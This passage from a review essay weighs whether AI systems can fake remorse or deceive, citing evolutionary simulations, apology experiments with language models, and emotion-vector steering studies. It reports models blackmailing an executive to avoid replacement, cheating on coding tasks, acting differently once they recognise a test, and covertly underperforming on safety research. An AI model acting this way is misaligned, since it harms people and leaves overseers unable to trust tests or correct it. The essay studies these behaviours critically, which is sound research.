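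The argument that deceptive AI will be more successful is weakest where it assumes that having more options leads to more success. Frank's theory is that people with fewer options can do better, because others choose them as partners. A company that lets an AI agent handle its bank account has good reason to prefer one that won't steal even when nobody is looking. Restraint can therefore be an advantage if customers can tell which agents have it. The argument is much stronger if they can't.

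The argument also defines selfishness broadly. An AI system counts as selfish if it spreads at the expense of others, which can include taking over a person's job. Many successful products would be selfish in this sense without deceiving anyone. Competition favours deception in particular only if deceptive systems gain more than they lose, which in the models depends on how often others detect them.

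Breeders can only select for what they can observe. This weakens another objection, that people choose which AI systems to keep, as breeders choose dogs, and breeders have produced tame animals. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies what happens when developers select AI models by an imperfect test.

Each model in the simulation has a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers, one for how good it looks on a test and one for how much good or harm it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good and does harm. Models with higher test scores are more likely to pass on their beliefs, regardless of how much good or harm the models do.

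In the simplest version, the two numbers follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation ρ, and deceptive beliefs initially make up this share of the total:

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

Half of all beliefs look good on the test, so the chance that a good-looking belief is harmful is twice as large:

| Correlation between test and true value (ρ) | Deceptive beliefs at the start | Harmful share of beliefs that look good |
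|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Even a test with a correlation of 0.8 passes one harmful belief for every four useful ones. Selection can then make deceptive beliefs more common, because it removes beliefs that look bad and keeps deceptive ones. With no correlation, deceptive beliefs rose from the expected 25% to about 35% by the end of the simulation. Some became fixed, meaning every model in the population had them.

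In another version, Eicher drew 10% of the beliefs from a deceptive group, and 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Comparing these figures exaggerates the effect of selection, because the 32% includes any harmful belief that looks good, even if it came from the simulation's neutral or benign groups.

Mutation let models score much higher on the test. Under strong selection, the average score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. But as selection got stronger in the populations with mutation, scores improved while the average true value fell slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083.

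Eicher also tried several remedies. On its own, changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the models' true value. Gradually making the test a better guide to true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Combining both remedies with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and left scores about the same. Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are necessary.

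Eicher's deceptive beliefs are much like false beards, because the good appearance and the harm are inherited together. But harm never reduces a model's success in Eicher's simulation, whereas real customers would abandon a system that kept deleting their files. The simulated models also never learn to recognise the test and behave differently during it. The simulation shows how harmful traits can survive an imperfect test, but it reveals little about how models would become better at deceiving.

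### Does an apology from a language model predict anything?

A language model can produce an apology as easily as any other sentence. Faking therefore has a lower cost than in most of the evolutionary models, where cooperation often depends on deception or apology being costly. In McNally and Jackson's example, deceivers couldn't remain a minority if the cost of deceiving was less than 0.05.

An apology that doesn't reduce a model's payoff could still be informative if the model tends to apologise when it is about to cooperate. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four commercial models in a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told two agents running on the same model how the last round had gone. Each agent decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and gave a reason. After seeing each other's decisions, both chose whether to cooperate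 in the next round.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised when they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 also apologised in some cases when they had done nothing wrong. The table shows what happened after an agent had exploited a cooperative partner and apologised:

| Model | Apologising agent then cooperates | Partner then cooperates |
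|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Claude's apologies were informative, because it cooperated only 41% of the time when it had exploited its partner and didn't apologise. Mistral's apologies could predict less cooperation. After both agents had defected, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% if it didn't. Because an apology can predict opposite behaviour in different models, a partner has to know the record of the model it is dealing with.

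The reasons agents gave weren't a reliable guide to their behaviour either. When agents had exploited a partner and said they wanted to repair trust, both players then cooperated in about 74% of cases with Claude, but only 23% with Mistral. Ufeoshi and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between words and behaviour, and don't conclude that the model was insincere.

Partners could also be too suspicious. Gemini agents almost always cooperated after apologising for exploiting a partner, but more than half of their partners defected. The partners may have doubted the apology or may have been retaliating.

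A second experiment let agents compensate their partners by taking on some of the partners' penalty points. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents compensated a partner they had exploited, but not when Claude or Mistral agents did. Taking on the points was probably not much of a sacrifice for any of the agents, because the points had no effect on later payoffs and each game ended after the next choice. The agents also lost nothing outside the game, unlike a person who gives up a week's wages.

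### What happens inside the model?

A language model cannot blush, but developers can examine its internal activity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, for patterns of activity linked to 171 emotion words.

For each emotion word, researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. They ran the stories through the model, averaged the resulting activity for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave one pattern, or "vector", for each emotion. The vectors also responded to situations that never named an emotion. For example, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose of a painkiller in a user's message rose to a dangerous level.

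To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model worked, a technique called steering. In one test, the model acted as a company's email assistant. It received information that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector and fell to 0% when they strengthened "calm".

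The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The cheating rate rose from about 5% when they suppressed the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they strengthened it. On one of these tasks, the model with the strengthened vector cheated without any visible sign of desperation in its written reasoning.

In the red-beard argument, an emotion causes both the behaviour and the visible sign, so one can't easily change without the other. In the AI system, the internal pattern changed behaviour without producing a sign. Weakening "calm" also increased cheating, but it did leave signs in the text, such as outbursts in capital letters. Someone relying on the text would therefore notice some of these states and miss others.

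Other AI models have such patterns too. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found them in nine small models from five families. Steering worked even on a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

None of this shows that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and the AI assistant. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the team found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant. Similarly, a novelist writing about a guilty character has to think about guilt without feeling guilty.

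### Can researchers see a model feigning?

Sofroniew and colleagues also found patterns for emotions that a situation implies but nobody expresses, which they call emotion deflection. They derived these patterns from dialogues in which a character hides one emotion and shows another, such as an employee who stays calm after losing a badly needed promotion. When they strengthened the pattern for hidden fear, a character whose life was in danger insisted that he wasn't afraid.

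The pattern for hidden anger became active when users insulted the assistant and it replied calmly, and also while the model wrote a polite blackmail email. The pattern probably represents the idea of not showing anger, rather than real anger that the model is hiding. The researchers note that strengthening it had little effect on how often the model blackmailed anyone, whereas real hidden anger might have made blackmail more common.

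The model can represent concealment, which is useful for writing believable characters, but showing that it feigns remorse would take different evidence. Researchers could compare how active the "guilty" and "remorseful" vectors are in apologies followed by better behaviour and in apologies followed by the same offence. If the vectors were active only in the first group, developers would have something like Frank's honest sign. The detailed case studies in this work cover blackmail, cheating and flattery, so they don't answer this question.

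Developers might use emotion vectors as an alarm. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, suggests watching for spikes in the vectors for desperation or panic and then checking the model's output more carefully. Such an alarm might catch problems that a list of forbidden acts would miss, because the same emotion can arise in many situations.

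But training can make the alarm less useful. If developers penalise a model for showing distress, it may learn to hide the distress while the pattern continues to affect its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that learning to hide distress could lead to other kinds of dishonesty. They also had to run the blackmail test on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised such tests so readily that it did not blackmail anyone. If a model can tell when it is being tested, its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

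OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

### Do human terms mislead researchers?

Words such as "deception" and "desperation" can make an experiment seem to show more than it does. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much research describing AI failures in human terms needs stronger evidence. They distinguish three kinds of claim:

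- A behavioural claim describes what a model does in a particular test.
- A functional claim describes the effects of that behaviour, such as misleading real users.
- A causal claim explains why the model behaves that way, and requires experiments that change the supposed cause and rule out other explanations.

Researchers often have evidence for the first kind of claim but use words that suggest the third. The apology experiment supports claims about behaviour. The steering experiments support the claim that certain patterns cause certain acts, but not that the model cheated because it felt desperate.

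Gupta and colleagues also tested two detectors that other researchers had trained to recognise deception from a model's internal activity. They gave the detectors examples that contained falsehoods but no deception, such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and an actor rehearsing a liar's lines. The detectors often labelled these deceptive. A detector of false remorse could fail in the same way, for example by reacting to any text about guilt.

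Small scoring choices also affect the results. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different AI judges and cut-off points, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. In another test, they trained a model on unpopular but harmless tastes in art, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Researchers need comparisons like this before they attribute misalignment to a particular kind of harmful training.

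One reply is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, because companies have used calls for more evidence to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues agree that weak evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, and object only to describing uncertain results as settled.

Anthropic defends human terms by arguing that "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern that changes behaviour, and that people who refuse to use such words may overlook this pattern. The two positions are compatible if researchers define their terms. For an AI system, "faked remorse" could mean an apology that makes a partner more willing to cooperate even though the system is no less likely to repeat the offence. This is close to Rosenstock and O'Connor's definition of a faker and requires no assumption about feelings.

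### How do people respond to emotion from machines?

False remorse benefits a faker only if someone believes it. People can treat animated characters with faces much as they treat other people, according to research cited in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026). *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a review of research on how people respond to artificial agents, cites an experiment with an online ball-tossing game. Participants treated AI agents as social beings without thinking about it, but younger participants did so less.

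*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, cites evidence that people find an AI system more intelligent and likeable if it accepts full blame and expresses empathy than if its apology seems insincere. These ratings measure how good the apology sounds. If developers train models to improve the ratings, they may be selecting for expressions of remorse without also selecting for better conduct.

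*Feeling Machines* (2025), a review of emotional AI, warns that people may mistake soothing replies for real empathy and become dependent on a system that rarely challenges them. It also reports that users often trust these systems a lot at first but lose that trust after delays, misunderstandings or clumsy replies to something intimate.

Judging a chatbot's sincerity by how smoothly it replies is a poor kind of vigilance, because a slow or awkward reply shows that the system performs badly, not that its concern is false. If users leave systems that seem awkward and stay with those that seem warm, competition will favour smoother displays of emotion. Emotional vigilance, in Dezecache and Mercier's sense, would require users to consider what a chatbot's developer gains from their trust, and whether the chatbot repeats a mistake after apologising for it.

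They can often check the second point immediately by asking the chatbot to do the same task again. Studies that only ask people to rate apologies can't show whether those people would make this check or change their minds after a repeated mistake.

### Are language models like psychopaths?

Some people compare chatbots to psychopaths because both can express sympathy without necessarily feeling it. A classification based on feeling and display would group a chatbot that says it is sorry but feels nothing with human fakers. The comparison is a useful warning not to treat fluent emotional language as evidence of a conscience.

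One result from the blackmail test gives the comparison some further support. When Sofroniew and colleagues weakened the "nervous" vector, the model blackmailed more often and expressed fewer moral doubts. This resembles Mealey's primary sociopaths, in whom less fear goes with less restraint. But the model learned from human writing, which contains many fearless and ruthless characters, so it may have reproduced this pattern without having anything like a psychopath's mind.

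The differences are more important. Psychopathic traits belong to a person with a body, a life history and interests of their own. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that a language model can have internal states that work somewhat like emotions and still lack a character. To have one, it would need three more things:

- a body or something similar to regulate, so that its states matter to it
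- continuity, so that emotional episodes add up to a history
- a model of itself that connects this history to lasting values

Zare accepts that a different architecture might meet these needs in another way. But if the argument is broadly right, calling a current language model a psychopath attributes too much to it. A psychopathic person's callousness is fairly stable, whereas instructions, steering or retraining can greatly change how a language model behaves. The comparison also suggests that the model deceives for its own benefit, but in many experiments it deceived because it was instructed to.

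### Could designers build guilt into machines?

Designers might make artificial agents more cooperative by giving them a rule that lowers their payoff after they defect, as in Pereira and colleagues' model of guilt. Ufeoshi and colleagues describe a proposal by Harland and colleagues called Act-Assess-Apologise, in which an AI agent identifies its own undesirable behaviour, apologises for it, and adapts its later actions to the user's preferences.

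When an AI system is designed to apologise and then change its later behaviour, users benefit from the change in behaviour. A system that only apologises is faking remorse, while the change in behaviour would help users even without an apology. This revives the old objection that guilt is redundant. Evolution could only modify the minds our ancestors already had, but designers can write a rule against cheating without also building in suffering.

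Unlike evolution, developers can also deliberately give an agent a trait that doesn't benefit it. Guilt that makes people confess to undiscovered wrongs can harm them, but a developer may want an AI system to have this trait, because hidden mistakes are easier to fix when the system reports them. The market could still select against confessing if customers prefer a system that never seems to make mistakes.

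More guilt would not always be better. Sofroniew and colleagues found that strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to flatter users, while weakening them made it harsher. Strengthening guilt might similarly make a model apologise for everything. In the games without any history, Mistral already apologised every time a partner exploited it, and all 30 games ended with both agents defecting.

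Guilt could still work as a commitment between agents with different owners, since a company has more reason to deal with another company's agent if that agent will lose by cheating. But the partner would have to verify that the agent has a guilt rule and can't switch it off. Otherwise, a company could claim that its agent follows the rule when it only apologises. Agents that can read each other's code could check a simple rule directly. A language model's dispositions are spread across billions of weights, so a partner would need independent tests of how the agent behaves after an apology, including when it has no sign that anyone is testing it.
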